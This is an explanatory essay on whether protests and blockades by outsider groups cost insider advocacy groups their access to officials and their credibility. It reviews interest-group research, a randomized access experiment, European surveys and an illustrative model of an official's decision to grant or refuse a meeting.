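# Whether outside agitation costs insiders their access and credibility

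## What access and credibility are, and how protest might cost them

Campaigns to change what a government or company does tend to have both insiders, who meet officials, comment on drafts and answer technical questions, and outsiders, who march, write angry open letters or block doors. Many insiders fear that the marches and blockades will get them shut out. Climate campaigners have argued about this for years. People who want tighter rules for advanced artificial intelligence now do too, since some of their organizations advise governments while others campaign in public for a halt to development.

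Suppose an adviser at an environmental charity meets the same three officials at the energy ministry every month. The evening before one meeting, she learns that another group with roughly the same aims has blocked the ministry's entrance. She had no part in it and knows nobody who did, but she still has to decide whether to ring her contact, what to say if he mentions the blockade, and whether to condemn the group. If he cancels the meeting, he may well cite a scheduling conflict, and she will not know whether that is the real reason.

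### Access, credibility and influence

The adviser could lose access, meaning regular opportunities to be heard by the people who decide, such as meetings, invitations to comment, a committee seat or an early look at a draft. Halpin and Fraussen (2017), in *Conceptualising the policy engagement of interest groups*, separate access from what they call involvement on the grounds that someone else has to grant access. Anyone can send a submission to an open consultation, but a seat on a closed advisory committee has to be granted by an official or politician. That person is the gatekeeper, and in a company the gatekeeper is a manager. Whatever protesters do outside the ministry, the adviser can still answer open consultations, but she needs her contact's consent for the monthly meeting.

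Access also varies in amount. In *More equal than others*, Weiler, Eichenberger and colleagues (2018) studied Swiss interest groups and treated access as the result of two decisions by policymakers, first whether to hear a group at all and then how much to hear it. Swiss policymakers let in citizen groups as readily as business associations and trade unions, but gave the business associations and unions more of their time. A policymaker annoyed by a blockade could therefore reduce a group's access without ending it, for example by still meeting the group but no longer sending it drafts. A record that shows only which groups got in would miss this change.

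Credibility is the extent to which an audience believes what a person or group says and considers them competent and honest. *The Question of Interest Group Influence* (Dür and De Bièvre, 2008) defines influence as control over political outcomes. A group has influence if its efforts bring the result closer to what it wanted.

Each of these can exist without the others. Weiler and colleagues allow for "pro forma" access, where policymakers let a group in but give it little attention. *Interest Groups and Public Policy*, a study of consultation in Britain, likewise finds a few groups with privileged status and a larger number in less influential positions. A group can also have influence without access. A large employer may not need a standing meeting to sway a ministry if it can threaten to move its investment abroad, which Dür and De Bièvre call structural power. *Pressure Groups* (2005)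 explores the argument that outsiders can set the political agenda, using the cases of obesity and divorced fathers' access to their children.

Someone can also have credibility without access, and the reverse. Officials may rely on a hydrologist's flood estimates for years and never invite her to anything. The same officials may meet a trade association every month because its members will have to carry out the policy, yet privately halve every cost figure it gives them. So the adviser could lose her access and keep her credibility, if her contact still believes her numbers but would rather nobody saw her in the building that week.

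Most research in this field measures access, largely because influence is so hard to measure. Dür and De Bièvre point out that groups exaggerate their demands in negotiations, so a group that got much less than it asked for was not necessarily weak. A group can also look powerful merely because public opinion already favoured its position. Binderkrantz and Hansen (2025), in *Rethinking Interest Group Access*, describe access as an intermediate objective that helps a group towards influence and is often easier to measure than power. However, a count of meetings does not show what the meetings achieved.

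### Insiders and outsiders

An insider works mainly through direct contact with decision-makers, and an outsider mainly through public pressure. Marsh, Toke and colleagues, in *Policy Networks and the Distinction Between Insider and Outsider Groups*, credit Grant with introducing the distinction in 1978. The corresponding activities are inside lobbying, which is direct and usually private, and outside lobbying, which works through the press and the public and ranges from advertising to civil disobedience.

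That is a wide range, and some activities in it raise more fear of losing access than others. *Customizing strategy* (Binderkrantz and Krøyer 2012), a survey of 579 Danish interest groups, separates press releases and calls to reporters from strikes, direct action, demonstrations and petitions, which it classes as protest. It does so because protest activities may be the hardest to reconcile with a close working relationship with officials. The protest category is still broad, since it includes both petitions and blockades.

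An organization can be both an insider and an outsider. *Interest Group Strategies* (Binderkrantz, 2005) reports that most Danish groups contact officials and members of parliament directly and also run media campaigns or mobilize their members. "Insider" and "outsider" describe where a group puts most of its effort.

### Three routes to a loss

An insider's organization can lose access or credibility through its own protest, as when its staff join the blockade under its banner. It can also lose them through harsh criticism alone, and a report that calls the minister a liar may be enough. Both kinds of loss are direct costs. If the organization does neither but loses access or credibility because of what someone else did, as in the adviser's case, the loss is an association cost.

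A group can avoid losing access or credibility over its own protests by keeping quiet. Silence does not protect it from losing them over another group's protests, and may make things worse if the gatekeeper reads it as approval. The group can try to change how the gatekeeper sees the connection, for instance with a disavowal, a public statement that separates it from the other group or from the act. The two kinds of loss also need separate evidence. Proof that ministries drop groups that block their doors would not show whether they also drop those groups' more polite allies.

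The line can blur in real cases, as when an employee joins a blockade on her day off or two groups turn out to share a funder. An association cost depends on the link the gatekeeper perceives. There is some reason to think that gatekeepers consider such links. *Ties that Count. Explaining interest group access to policy makers* (2014), on Dutch interest groups, argues that a group's place in a coalition and its relations outside that coalition affect its chances of access. This makes association costs plausible but doesn't show that radical allies in particular do harm.

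### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the worry is an argument with four premises.

1. Gatekeepers give access at their own discretion and in return for something.
2. When a group protests or criticizes harshly, gatekeepers withdraw its access.
3. Gatekeepers also charge moderates with what radicals do.
4. The access lost is worth more than the pressure gained.

Credibility matters to premise 1 because reliable information is one of the things a group can offer in return for access, and a group has less to offer if officials no longer believe it.

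Someone who fears the effects of her own organization's protests relies on premises 1, 2 and 4. The adviser, who fears the effects of other people's protests, relies on premises 1, 3 and 4. Either fear could be justified even if the other is mistaken.

Premise 1 is the least controversial, but it supports the worry less than it seems to. Because access is discretionary, officials can withdraw it, but because it is also an exchange, they lose something when they do. Halpin and Fraussen's list of what groups offer in return includes expertise, the capacity to put a policy into effect, and the ability to shape public opinion. A large march might be good evidence of that last ability. Kollman (1998) argues in *Outside Lobbying* that interest group leaders in Washington mobilize the public partly to demonstrate popular support to Congress. So exchange theories of lobbying, which treat access as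 a trade, do not by themselves establish premise 2.

Premise 3 concerns the radical flank, the part of a movement whose demands or tactics are more extreme than those of its moderates. Researchers also consider the opposite possibility, that a radical flank makes moderates look more reasonable by comparison.

Premise 4 compares a loss with a gain, but the two may fall to different people. The adviser loses her meeting, while any pressure from the blockade helps everyone who shares the cause. She could therefore be mistaken in thinking the blockade hurt the cause, even if it did hurt her.

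### What would count as evidence

Evidence for premise 2 or 3 would be a fall in meetings, invitations or trust after the agitation, relative to similar groups not exposed to it over the same period. Suppose the adviser's charity had twelve meetings with ministers and officials in the year before the blockade and eight in the year after, a loss of four. Suppose also that an election fell in between, and that comparable charities in other fields went from twelve meetings to nine. The adviser's charity would probably have lost three of the four meetings anyway, which leaves one to attribute to the blockade. Researchers call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that, without the agitation, both sets of groups would have changed by the same amount.

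It is hard to choose a comparison group for measuring what insiders lose by being associated with protesters. Another climate charity is the most similar to the adviser's, but officials may blame it for the blockade too. Both charities would then lose meetings, and the difference between them would be close to zero. Officials would not blame a housing charity, but it is much less similar to the adviser's.

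Mary-Hunter McDonnell and Timothy Werner used the method to study a related question, whether companies targeted by consumer boycotts lose standing with American politicians. In *Blacklisted Benefactors*, an early version of the study, they gathered 203 cases of boycotted firms from six large newspapers between 1990 and 2007. They paired each firm with one in the same industry, of similar size and reputation, that had not been boycotted. They then compared the two groups' campaign contributions before and after the boycotts, including the share that politicians sent back. McDonnell later told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, that refunds almost doubled after a boycott, and that the boycotted firms also appeared at fewer congressional hearings and received fewer government contracts.

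McDonnell and Werner call their explanation "associative risk", meaning that politicians fear a firm's bad reputation will damage their own. The study shows that gatekeepers sometimes drop a partner to protect their reputations, as premise 3 requires, but not that they would drop the adviser. The firms in the study were themselves accused of wrongdoing and targeted by protesters, whereas she merely agrees with some of the protesters. The refunds also came mainly from Democrats, so gatekeepers did not all respond alike.

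According to Werner's interview with Brooks in *Q&A*, boycotted firms moved their political activity into channels that outsiders find harder to trace, such as lobbying and personal donations by chief executives. A similar shift could make lost access hard to measure. An official who takes the adviser off his published calendar might still phone her, in which case the calendar would overstate how much access she had lost.

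Most of the evidence people offer for the worry falls well short of this standard. Anecdotes usually consist of a cancelled meeting and a guess at the reason. People also remember meetings that were cancelled after a protest better than the ones that went ahead. An official's warning that protest is making cooperation difficult isn't conclusive either, because the official has an obvious interest in stopping the protest.

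Surveys of campaigners' fears are more systematic, but they measure fear rather than lost access. In the Sheila McKechnie Foundation's *SMK Campaigner Survey 2025/26* (2026), 29.5% of 166 British campaigners worried about bad reactions from politicians, while 49.4% felt free to speak out as far as the law allows. About 37% felt that national politicians were getting harder to reach, which is closer to a report of lost access. But those who thought conditions had worsened blamed hostile legislation, polarisation, lack of money and public apathy, and the survey did not test whether anyone had lost a meeting because of their protest. In the United States, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Fearing Retaliation, Loss of Funding, Many Nonprofits Stay Quiet on Trump* (2025) reported a survey of 340 communications staff at nonprofits and foundations, of whom 63% feared government retaliation or loss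 of funding for their advocacy. Such fears may be well founded, but when people keep quiet because of them, there is no evidence of what would have happened if they had spoken.

Asking groups how much access they have is better than asking what they fear. But Weiler and colleagues warn that groups may misreport their access, and they prefer evidence that a researcher can check, such as seats on advisory committees. Belli and Beyers compare these two ways of measuring access in *Access. A Note on Operationalization and Measurements*.

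### Selection effects

Even perfect records can mislead if the groups that protest already differed from those that don't. A selection effect is a false pattern that arises because the groups a researcher observes differ from those left out, or because groups choose tactics to suit the access they already have.

Suppose that fifty of a hundred groups have regular meetings at a ministry, and that the ministry ignores protest entirely. The groups with meetings have little reason to march, so only five of them do, while thirty of the groups without meetings march. A survey of all hundred would find that 14% of the protesters have regular meetings, against 69% of the others. Protest would appear to badly damage access, even though no group lost a meeting because of it.

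Some groups probably protest because they already lack access. Weiler and Brändli (2015) compared Swiss and German groups in *Inside vs. Outside Lobbying*. They argue that groups promoting broad causes often lack the direct contact with policymakers that business associations and unions have, and turn to outside tactics because they have no alternative. Binderkrantz and Krøyer, citing earlier Danish work, note that the minority of groups using civil disobedience and direct action are less active towards public servants than other groups are. Officials may have shut some of these groups out, while others may never have asked for a meeting.

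Selection can also hide a real risk to access. A rail union can strike and still expect a call from the transport minister the next day, because the trains do not run without its members. A small charity that depends on one official's goodwill does not protest. If only groups as secure as the union protest, researchers will find that protesters keep their access, but will not see what the charity might have lost by protesting.

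Following the same groups over time removes some of these distortions, since it compares each group with its own past. It does not remove all of them, because the events that cause a protest can also reduce access. A blockade may come just after a government has turned against the cause, for example by cancelling a subsidy or approving an oil field. That turn might have ended the adviser's monthly meeting even without the blockade.

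## Why officials give access, and when they would withdraw it

Premise 1 treats access as an exchange, but political scientists disagree about what officials want in return. The answer affects how much the adviser has to fear losing access. An official who meets her to get cost estimates has different reasons to stop than one who meets her to learn what voters think.

### What officials want from groups

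*Gaining Access* (Hansen, 1991) traces the American farm lobby's dealings with Congress from 1919 to 1981. Members of Congress cannot be sure which policy positions will help them win re-election, and a group with supporters in their districts may know more about this than they do. Such a group can offer members electoral intelligence in Washington and favourable publicity at home, and in return they give its views a serious hearing. Many groups offer this, so each member has to choose a few to consult closely.

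A group therefore has to be more useful than its rivals, or it can lose its place. The American Farm Bureau, once the leading farm organization, lost influence in Congress to groups that each represented a single commodity, such as dairy. A review of Hansen's book for FEE, an American free-market foundation, gives specialization as one reason. Another was that the commodity groups mostly supported the existing farm programmes in the 1950s and 1960s, while the Farm Bureau worked against them. So a group can lose privileged access through policy disagreement and competition, without any protest.

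In *Corporate Lobbying in the European Union*, Bouwen (2002) called the things officials want from lobbyists "access goods". These are mainly information, such as technical expertise or knowledge of what a whole industry wants, and different institutions want different goods. In a later study of the European Parliament, based largely on 27 semi-structured interviews, Bouwen (2004) found that European and national associations had similar access to the economic affairs committee, while individual companies and consultants had much less. A plausible reason is that an association, unlike a single company, can tell the committee what a whole sector will accept.

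Both accounts treat lobbying as a trade, but some facts don't fit that view well. Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. Many think tanks and public interest groups have no money to give and few members to mobilize, yet congressional offices let them in and sometimes seek them out. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, explain this by treating lobbying as help for allies. A legislator cares about more issues than her staff can handle. A lobbyist who shares one of her aims helps her do more for it by bringing research, drafts and news of how colleagues will vote.

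Hall and Deardorff compare this help to a matching grant, which requires the recipient to contribute something of her own. In their example, a lobbyist brings a legislator a good idea for an amendment, and she tells an assistant to drop his other work and develop it with the lobbyist. The office then does more on the shared issue and less on others, though nobody has changed the legislator's mind. Serlin and You (2026) likewise judge that much of the evidence conflicts with the older view of lobbying as a quid pro quo.

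If the subsidy theory is right, a legislator who shuts out a friendly group loses free labour for something she wants to achieve. Legislators who oppose the group's aims have little access to withdraw, because its lobbyists seldom visit them. The group therefore risks the most access when it protests against an ally, but allies also have the most to lose by cutting it off.

The theory gives no particular reason to think that a group loses access by taking a loud public position. Hall and Deardorff note that legislators learn which groups share their aims partly from press releases, reports and testimony. They do warn against dishonesty, writing that "lying can ruin a lobbyist on Capitol Hill" and that even a reputation for dissembling can end a lobbyist's access. Protest could still do harm if it made an ally doubt that the group shared her aims.

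### The conduct officials expect

British writers on insider groups put more weight on behaviour. According to the History Learning Site, a teaching resource, insiders generally keep to the "rules of the game" by respecting confidences and not attacking ministers in public. This describes the custom but not how often ministers punish a breach.

The two rules protect different things. An official can show the adviser an early draft only if he trusts her not to leak it, so her discretion is part of what she offers him. A march against a published bill may well annoy him, but it reveals nothing he shared in confidence. For sharing drafts, a rude group that keeps secrets would be a better partner than a polite one that leaks.

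Good conduct does not guarantee much in return either. Maloney, Jordan and McLaughlin argue in *Interest Groups and Public Policy* that the usual insider/outsider typology confuses a group's strategy, which the group chooses, with its status, which depends on the government. They also distinguish consultation from bargaining and negotiation. A charity may follow every rule for years and still be only one of the many groups the ministry consults.

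Conversely, a high-status group may be able to bend the rules. Grant reviewed his insider/outsider distinction in *Pressure Politics* (2004) and thought it was still partly valid, though changes in British politics had opened it to new criticisms. A year later, *Pressure Groups* noted increasing cooperation between the National Farmers' Union, an insider, and Farmers for Action, an outsider group. The union presumably did not expect the association to do it much harm, or thought the harm worth accepting.

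### An experiment on who gets a meeting

Officials would meet more often with friendly groups even if they attached no conditions to access, so simply comparing groups cannot show what officials respond to. Kalla and Broockman avoided this problem with a randomized experiment in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal American group, asked 191 members of the House of Representatives for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. All belonged to the same party, and none had yet cosponsored the bill.

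In each district, about a dozen CREDO members who had given money to political campaigns agreed to attend. The researchers sorted the offices into 64 small sets, nearly all of three, that were alike in traits such as the legislator's ideology and environmental voting record. One randomly chosen office in each set received an email describing the visitors as donors. The others received the same email, except that it described the visitors as constituents. Neither version implied that the visitors had given to that particular legislator.

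Before seeing any results, the researchers ranked the people an office might send, from the member of Congress down to a local caseworker. The table shows the share of offices that offered a meeting with someone at each level or above.

| Most senior person offered | Told "constituents" | Told "donors" |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% |
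| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The donors did much better at the senior levels. If the word "donors" had made no difference, gaps as large as those in the second and third rows would have arisen by chance less than 1% of the time. The gap for members of Congress alone is less certain (p = 0.07), and chance could easily explain the gap in the last row. Because the numbers are small (in the second row, 12.5% is eight offices out of 64, and 2.4% is three out of 127), the direction of the effect is more certain than its exact size.

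This is good evidence that access to senior people is scarce and discretionary. Changing a few words affected who came to the meeting, even though the group, the bill and the request were the same. Gatekeepers seem to have adjusted how much access they gave more than whether they gave any.

The experiment is weaker evidence about what the offices hoped to get. The offices may have wanted donations, but Kalla and Broockman point out that they may also have assumed donors were better informed or cared more about the issue. The experiment also doesn't test premise 2, because the emails added something attractive to the request. To test protest in the same way, researchers would tell randomly chosen offices that the visitors' organization had recently demonstrated outside a legislator's door.

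### A model of the gatekeeper's decision

A small model helps to show how agitation could push the decision either way. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. The gatekeeper meets the group if

b + k − c − pL ≥ 0

Here b is the value of the group's information, k is the public cost of refusing to meet the group, and c is the cost of the time spent. The probability that the meeting will embarrass the gatekeeper is p, and L is the damage if it does, so pL is the expected damage. Awad and Minaudier (2025), in *Persuasive lobbying and the value of connections*, allow that the policymaker a group would most like to reach may refuse access because of the risk to his reputation.

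Suppose b = 5, k = 0, c = 2 and L = 20, and p is 0.05 before the blockade. The expected damage is 1 and the total is 5 − 2 − 1 = 2, so the adviser gets her meeting. The blockade then raises p to 0.3, because a journalist might now ask why the ministry is talking to these people. The expected damage rises to 6 and the total falls to −3, so the official cancels the meeting.

Suppose the blockade has also drawn attention to whom the ministry will and won't see, so that refusing carries a public penalty of 4. The total goes back up to 1 and the meeting goes ahead. The official now cancels only once p passes 0.35, instead of 0.15 with no penalty.

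k protects the adviser only if other people notice the refusal. Her monthly meeting is private, and hardly anyone would know if it stopped. Removing someone from a published advisory committee, however, could become a news story. The same blockade might therefore end an informal relationship but not a formal one.

The damage L also varies with the kind of contact. A photographed meeting with the minister might have an L of 20, and a phone call to a junior official an L of 5. If the other numbers stay as they were after the blockade and there is no public penalty for refusing, the call is still worth 5 − 2 − 1.5 = 1.5 to the official, so he would take it even though he would cancel the meeting.

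Agitation can also raise b, the value of the adviser's information. After a very large march, the ministry may urgently need to know which concession would satisfy the marchers, and the adviser may be one of the few people who can tell it. If b rises from 5 to 9, the total is 1 even with p at 0.3 and no public penalty for refusal. This is close to Hansen's account, in which politicians listen to groups that can reduce their uncertainty about voters.

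But b is only the value a group adds to what the official can get elsewhere, so groups that are easy to replace have the most reason to fear agitation. If a quieter charity can already supply information worth 4, the adviser's adds only 1, and the total is −2 even before the blockade.

Together, these cases suggest that agitation reduces insiders' access when it makes contact with them embarrassing and officials can refuse them unnoticed and get the same help elsewhere. It increases access when it makes refusal conspicuous or gives officials a problem they need help with. A blockade can have both kinds of effect.

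The model leaves out anger and deterrence. A minister might refuse a meeting that would help him, even when the model's total is positive, to show other groups that blockades have consequences. The model would then understate the risk to a group that protested itself. Deterrence is a weaker reason to punish the adviser, who had no say in the blockade, unless the minister thinks she could restrain the people who took part.

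### Private lobbying with a public campaign in reserve

A group can also gain when an official believes it could campaign in public. In *Lobbying, Inside and Out*, Wolton (2016) built a formal model of how private lobbying and public campaigning interact. A politician and one group want a large reform, while a second group prefers things as they are. Each group knows whether it is strong, meaning that it can campaign cheaply, but the politician does not.

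First, the groups can spend money on inside lobbying, which may signal their strength. The politician then decides how large a reform to propose, and finally the groups decide whether to campaign in public. Inside lobbying can therefore affect what the bill contains, while outside lobbying affects whether it passes.

As an invented example, suppose the reform is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. A public campaign would have an even chance of defeating the bill, but it would cost the opposing group as much as a reform of 0.2. Against a reform of 0.4, a campaign would cut the group's expected loss from 0.4 to 0.2, which only offsets the campaign's cost, so the group gains nothing by fighting. It would fight any larger reform. A politician who believes that the group is strong may therefore propose 0.4 and avoid the fight.

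In that case the group has changed the bill without campaigning. In Wolton's model, opponents of a reform campaign in public only when they have failed to win a compromise. Because of the same selection effect, a researcher who compared groups would find that those campaigning against reforms had got less of what they wanted, and might wrongly blame the campaigning.

By contrast, if the politician learns that a group seeking change is strong, she may propose the full reform, because she expects the group to help defend it in public. The group gets a bolder bill but has to pay for the campaign. A weak group may even spend money on inside lobbying to "plead poverty", as Wolton puts it, and show that it could not afford a campaign. In the version Wolton published in 2021, inside lobbying is therefore associated with compromise, and outside lobbying with comprehensive reform and the power of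 groups seeking change.

For a climate charity dealing with a sympathetic minister, this is a reason to keep its ability to campaign. It helps less with the adviser's problem, because nobody in Wolton's model can refuse a meeting, and the game ends after one bill, so the groups have no future access to lose. The supportive group also campaigns for the politician's own proposal, so the model doesn't cover how she would respond to a group that blocked her ministry's entrance.

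### Rewards for groups that reduce conflict

Officials may also value groups that make their work calmer. *The Logic of Brokerage* (Hanegraaff, Pritoni and colleagues, 2026) argues that policymakers want workable compromises and reward groups that can talk to the other side by giving them a lasting place in policymaking. One of its examples is Denmark's "green tripartite", in which a major environmental organization and business associations helped prepare the way for a tax on farm emissions.

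They tested part of this argument with survey answers from roughly 2,000 interest groups in Belgium, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Slovenia and Sweden. About 42% of the groups said they networked at least once a year with organizations whose interests conflicted with their own, but fewer than 6% did so monthly. Groups that concentrated on inside lobbying were more likely to have such contacts, and so were groups that worked on many issues. This held after the researchers accounted for the groups' budgets and how often they formed coalitions with allies.

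Citizen groups were less likely than business groups to network with opponents. Hanegraaff and colleagues think citizen groups risk more damage to their reputations, and give the hypothetical example of Amnesty International networking with an arms manufacturer over cluster munitions. An insider can thus lose credibility with her own supporters by seeming too accommodating, while she worries about losing it with officials by seeming too radical. The evidence on members is less clear, since groups whose members had more influence over policy positions were not significantly less likely to network with opponents.

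The survey measured neither the reward nor the damage to reputation. It shows that insiders have more contact with opponents, but not that officials gave them access because of that contact. The researchers acknowledge that causation may run both ways, since groups already involved in policymaking may become more willing to compromise.

Even if officials reward compromise, a group that engages in public conflict can still keep its access. Trade unions in the survey did not differ significantly from business associations in how much they dealt with opponents, even though unions strike when negotiations fail. Officials and employers know roughly what a union wants and what would end a strike. A group that blocks a ministry without making a negotiable demand would be much harder to use as a broker.

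### Whether officials can afford to drop their critics

This account may overstate how freely officials can grant or refuse access, because they need groups for legitimacy as well as for information. A minister who consulted only her supporters would find it harder to present a policy as fair, so critics have leverage beyond the information they provide.

Albareda, Saz-Carranza and colleagues (2022) offer some support for this in *Lobbying the executive branch*, which examines the meetings of 3,359 interest groups with the European Commission between 2014 and 2021. They reasoned that commissioners, who are in the public eye, need to look even-handed, while senior civil servants work out of sight and mainly need technical expertise. The civil servants were more likely to meet business groups than nongovernmental organizations, as were the commissioners' political advisers. The commissioners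 themselves showed no significant bias towards either.

That result fits the idea that looking one-sided harms visible politicians. It does not show that they keep meeting groups that attack them, because the study compared types of group, not critics with friends. The researchers had also expected commissioners to favour nongovernmental organizations, and political advisers to treat both sides equally, but they found neither.

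The objection is right that officials cannot drop all their critics, but any one critic has much less protection. A commissioner who wants to be seen with environmentalists can usually choose among several organizations, and may well choose one that has not embarrassed her. She can also keep a critic on with only token access. Officials' need for legitimacy best protects a particular organization when no other group could plausibly speak for the same people, or when journalists would notice its absence.

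Public exposure makes both a refusal and an embarrassing meeting more damaging for a minister. The officials the adviser meets each month attract less attention, so they have less reason to fear being seen with her. But if they decide that her figures are no longer worth the trouble and stop meeting her, few people outside the ministry will ever know.

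## Whether groups that campaign in public have less access

If premise 2 held in general, groups that campaign in public would have less access than similar groups that stay quiet. Several large surveys have asked groups about both their public campaigning and their direct contact with officials, and the answers do not fit that prediction well. Before these surveys, many European political scientists expected roughly what premise 2 predicts. They saw direct contact as the best route to influence and public campaigning as a fallback for groups that could not get it, and they thought an insider who courted publicity would put her relationships at risk.

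### The Danish survey

The most detailed figures come from Denmark. For her doctoral thesis, *Magtens midler* ("The Means of Power"), Binderkrantz (2005) surveyed the country's national interest groups, and 1,229 of them, about 70%, replied. She asked how often they used each of a long list of tactics and how important each one was to them. She used the answers to build scores for contact with officials, contact with parliament, media work, and the mobilization of members and supporters.

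She also divided mobilization into conventional and confrontational kinds. The first includes holding debates and urging members to contact decision-makers or write to newspapers. The second covers demonstrations, petitions, strikes, civil disobedience and unlawful direct action.

A group's score for contact with officials mostly reflects its own effort, since anyone can answer an open consultation. Binderkrantz also measures what she calls privileged position, which is closer to access. This measure draws on whether officials send a group draft bills, ask it to sit on public committees, and involve it in choosing a committee's other members and agenda.

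| Type of campaigning | Correlation with contact with officials | Change in campaigning score per extra point of privileged position |
|---|---|---|
| Media work | 0.459 | +0.122 |
| Conventional mobilization | 0.380 | +0.119 |
| Confrontational mobilization | 0.017 | −0.016 |

Correlations range from −1, where groups that do more of one thing do correspondingly less of the other, to 1, where they do correspondingly more. The last column adjusts for differences in group type, political staff, competition for members, breadth of political work and several other traits. Chance could easily explain both figures in the bottom row, but not the other four.

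Groups with a privileged position did more media work and more conventional mobilization than other groups, and used confrontation about as much. Across more than 1,100 Danish groups, the correlation between confrontation and contact with officials was 0.017, with a margin of error of about 0.06 either way. A strong negative relation between the two is therefore very unlikely among Danish groups as a whole.

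Confrontational groups also tended to be more active towards parliament than other groups (correlation 0.255). Groups that promote broad causes may explain some of this, because they favoured both parliament and protest.

Binderkrantz cites earlier writers on why publicity and access might coexist. Officials may accept that a group has to show its members it is fighting for them, even if the coverage is uncomfortable. Wyn Grant, who introduced the insider/outsider distinction, thought that groups could combine negotiation with "responsible" media work but would find it very hard to combine with confrontation. Other researchers note that well-resourced groups can more easily get coverage without spectacular methods. If officials object only to stunts, seeking publicity will be riskier for a poor group that needs a stunt to get noticed.

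### How little disruption the survey contains

The bottom row of the table provides less evidence about blockades than it seems to. In the survey, 92.4% of groups said that strikes, civil disobedience and illegal actions were not important to their work, and 70.5% said the same of lawful demonstrations and similar actions. A group could get a confrontational score by collecting signatures, which would offend few officials.

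Binderkrantz looked separately at the groups that made most use of the rarer tactics, which were the three confrontational tactics and paid advertising. Fewer than 2% of the sample, at most 24 groups, used two or more of these at least fairly often. Among them, the groups that used more confrontation tended to make less use of several ways of approaching officials. This is the closest the survey comes to the pattern that premise 2 predicts.

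But many of these groups had links to the far left, and Binderkrantz thinks they probably avoided officials because they saw the existing system as illegitimate. If so, they did not lose access, because they never wanted it.

With so few disruptive groups, a real penalty could barely show in the overall figures. Suppose that 2% of groups regularly blockade ministries, and that officials see them much less than other groups, by half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores are spread). The correlation between blockading and contact across the whole sample would be about −0.07, barely outside the margin of error. If a researcher combined blockades with petitions in a single score, the correlation might disappear.

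### Publicity and access elsewhere in Europe

Studies outside Denmark also find that groups combine publicity with access. Beyers (2004), in *Voice and Access*, examined how far European associations combined public strategies with inside lobbying of the European Union. An earlier version of the study (Beyers 2002), which used evidence from officials and associations, found that associations generally used both strategies and that the two did not contradict each other. Associations directed many of their attempts to turn an issue into a public dispute at the European Parliament and, to some extent, at the Council, which represents national governments.

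In the later version, Beyers reports that institutional conditions significantly affected whether and how associations combined the two approaches. This suggests that the risk of campaigning depends partly on whom a group wants to reach. An elected member of the European Parliament may welcome a public argument that a civil servant would rather avoid. Beyers's conclusion is about public campaigning in general, not blockades specifically.

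Pritoni, Feo and Panaro, in *Still the Weapons of the Weak?*, studied the link between tactics and institutional access more directly, using a sample of about 1,000 groups in Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands. Earlier researchers had described outside lobbying as a weapon of the weak, which groups resort to when they lack access. Pritoni and colleagues found that this no longer holds for media tactics. They argue that policymakers now do more of their work under public scrutiny, which makes media work more attractive to groups and increases its effect on their access. Their evidence does not cover demonstrations or direct action.

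### Movements and interest groups in Sweden

The Swedish study *Social movements and interest groups compared* (Johansson, Scaramuzzino and Wennerhag, 2019) does separate media work from protest. It used a 2012–2013 survey and selected 483 organizations that clearly belonged to one of three types. Of these, 111 were conventional interest groups, such as trade and employers' associations; 234 came from older social movements, including trade unions, temperance societies and pensioners' associations; and 138 came from newer movements, such as those for women's rights, peace and the environment.

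About half the movement organizations had used demonstrations to influence politics (48% of the older type and 52% of the newer), compared with 13% of the interest groups. Yet the newer movement organizations were also the most likely to have contacted national officials (61%, compared with 43% of interest groups). This gap remained after adjusting for membership, staff and whether a group was local or national.

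An invitation from officials is better evidence of access than a phone call to them, which they can ignore. Johansson and colleagues asked organizations about taking part in national panels, reference groups and similar dialogues at the authorities' invitation. The shares that took part were 44% for newer movements, 36% for older ones and 40% for interest groups, differences small enough to be due to chance. The authorities therefore do not seem to have excluded, as a class, the kinds of organization that demonstrate most.

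These averages do not show that the individual organizations that demonstrated kept their places on panels. If 52% of newer movement organizations demonstrate and 44% sit on panels, the shares total 96%, so it is possible that no organization does both. That is improbable, but averages for whole types of organization cannot rule out considerable sorting, in which some women's organizations, for example, sit on panels while others demonstrate. An organization also counted as using a tactic even if it did so only rarely, so one march was enough for it to count as demonstrating.

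Sweden may also be unusually tolerant of public criticism, and officials elsewhere might be quicker to take offence. Johansson and colleagues describe a Swedish culture of advocacy in which civil society groups are not only allowed but expected to criticize public policy.

### How a positive correlation can hide a penalty

Even for media work, a positive correlation with access does not prove that campaigning is harmless. Large groups have the staff to do more of everything, and officials may want to meet them whether or not they campaign. In the invented example below, campaigning makes both large and small groups less likely to have regular meetings with officials.

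| Groups | Number | With regular meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Large, campaigning | 80 | 56 (70%) |
| Large, quiet | 20 | 18 (90%) |
| Small, campaigning | 20 | 2 (10%) |
| Small, quiet | 80 | 24 (30%) |
| All campaigning groups | 100 | 58 (58%) |
| All quiet groups | 100 | 42 (42%) |

Campaigning lowers the share of groups that have meetings by 20 percentage points, whether the groups are large or small. Campaigners are still more likely to have meetings overall, because most of them are large groups, which are more likely to have meetings. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

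The surveys give some reason to think that certain traits, such as size, make groups more likely both to campaign in public and to contact policymakers. In Sweden, organizations with more than 1,000 members were much more likely than those with fewer than 100 to use the mass media and to demonstrate, and they were also more likely to contact politicians and officials. A group's goals can have a similar effect. Binderkrantz and Krøyer found that groups pursuing goals that allow for compromise, such as pay claims, were more active in every kind of strategy.

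Binderkrantz's adjustments deal with part of the problem. In her data, groups with more political staff did much more media work, but privileged groups still did more than others after she adjusted for staff numbers. Staff numbers made almost no difference to confrontation after she adjusted for other traits, so wealth is a poor explanation for the near-zero result on confrontation. But she could adjust only for what the questionnaire measured, and it could not show how much officials valued a group's information or how easily they could get it elsewhere.

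A one-time survey also fails to identify groups that have given up. Suppose a ministry stops meeting with a small charity because the charity protested, and the charity then closes its policy office. The next survey will either record no meetings and no protests for the charity or leave it out. If the charity is included, its punishment for protesting would strengthen the positive correlation between campaigning and access.

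A questionnaire can also miss a penalty if groups time their publicity to avoid it. Danish researchers whom Binderkrantz cites suggest that groups avoid the media while they are negotiating closely with officials, and return to it if the result looks unacceptable. The adviser's charity might run advertisements in March, keep silent during talks in June and go back to the newspapers in September. In a questionnaire, it would appear to combine public campaigning and private talks easily, even if advertisements in June would have ended the talks.

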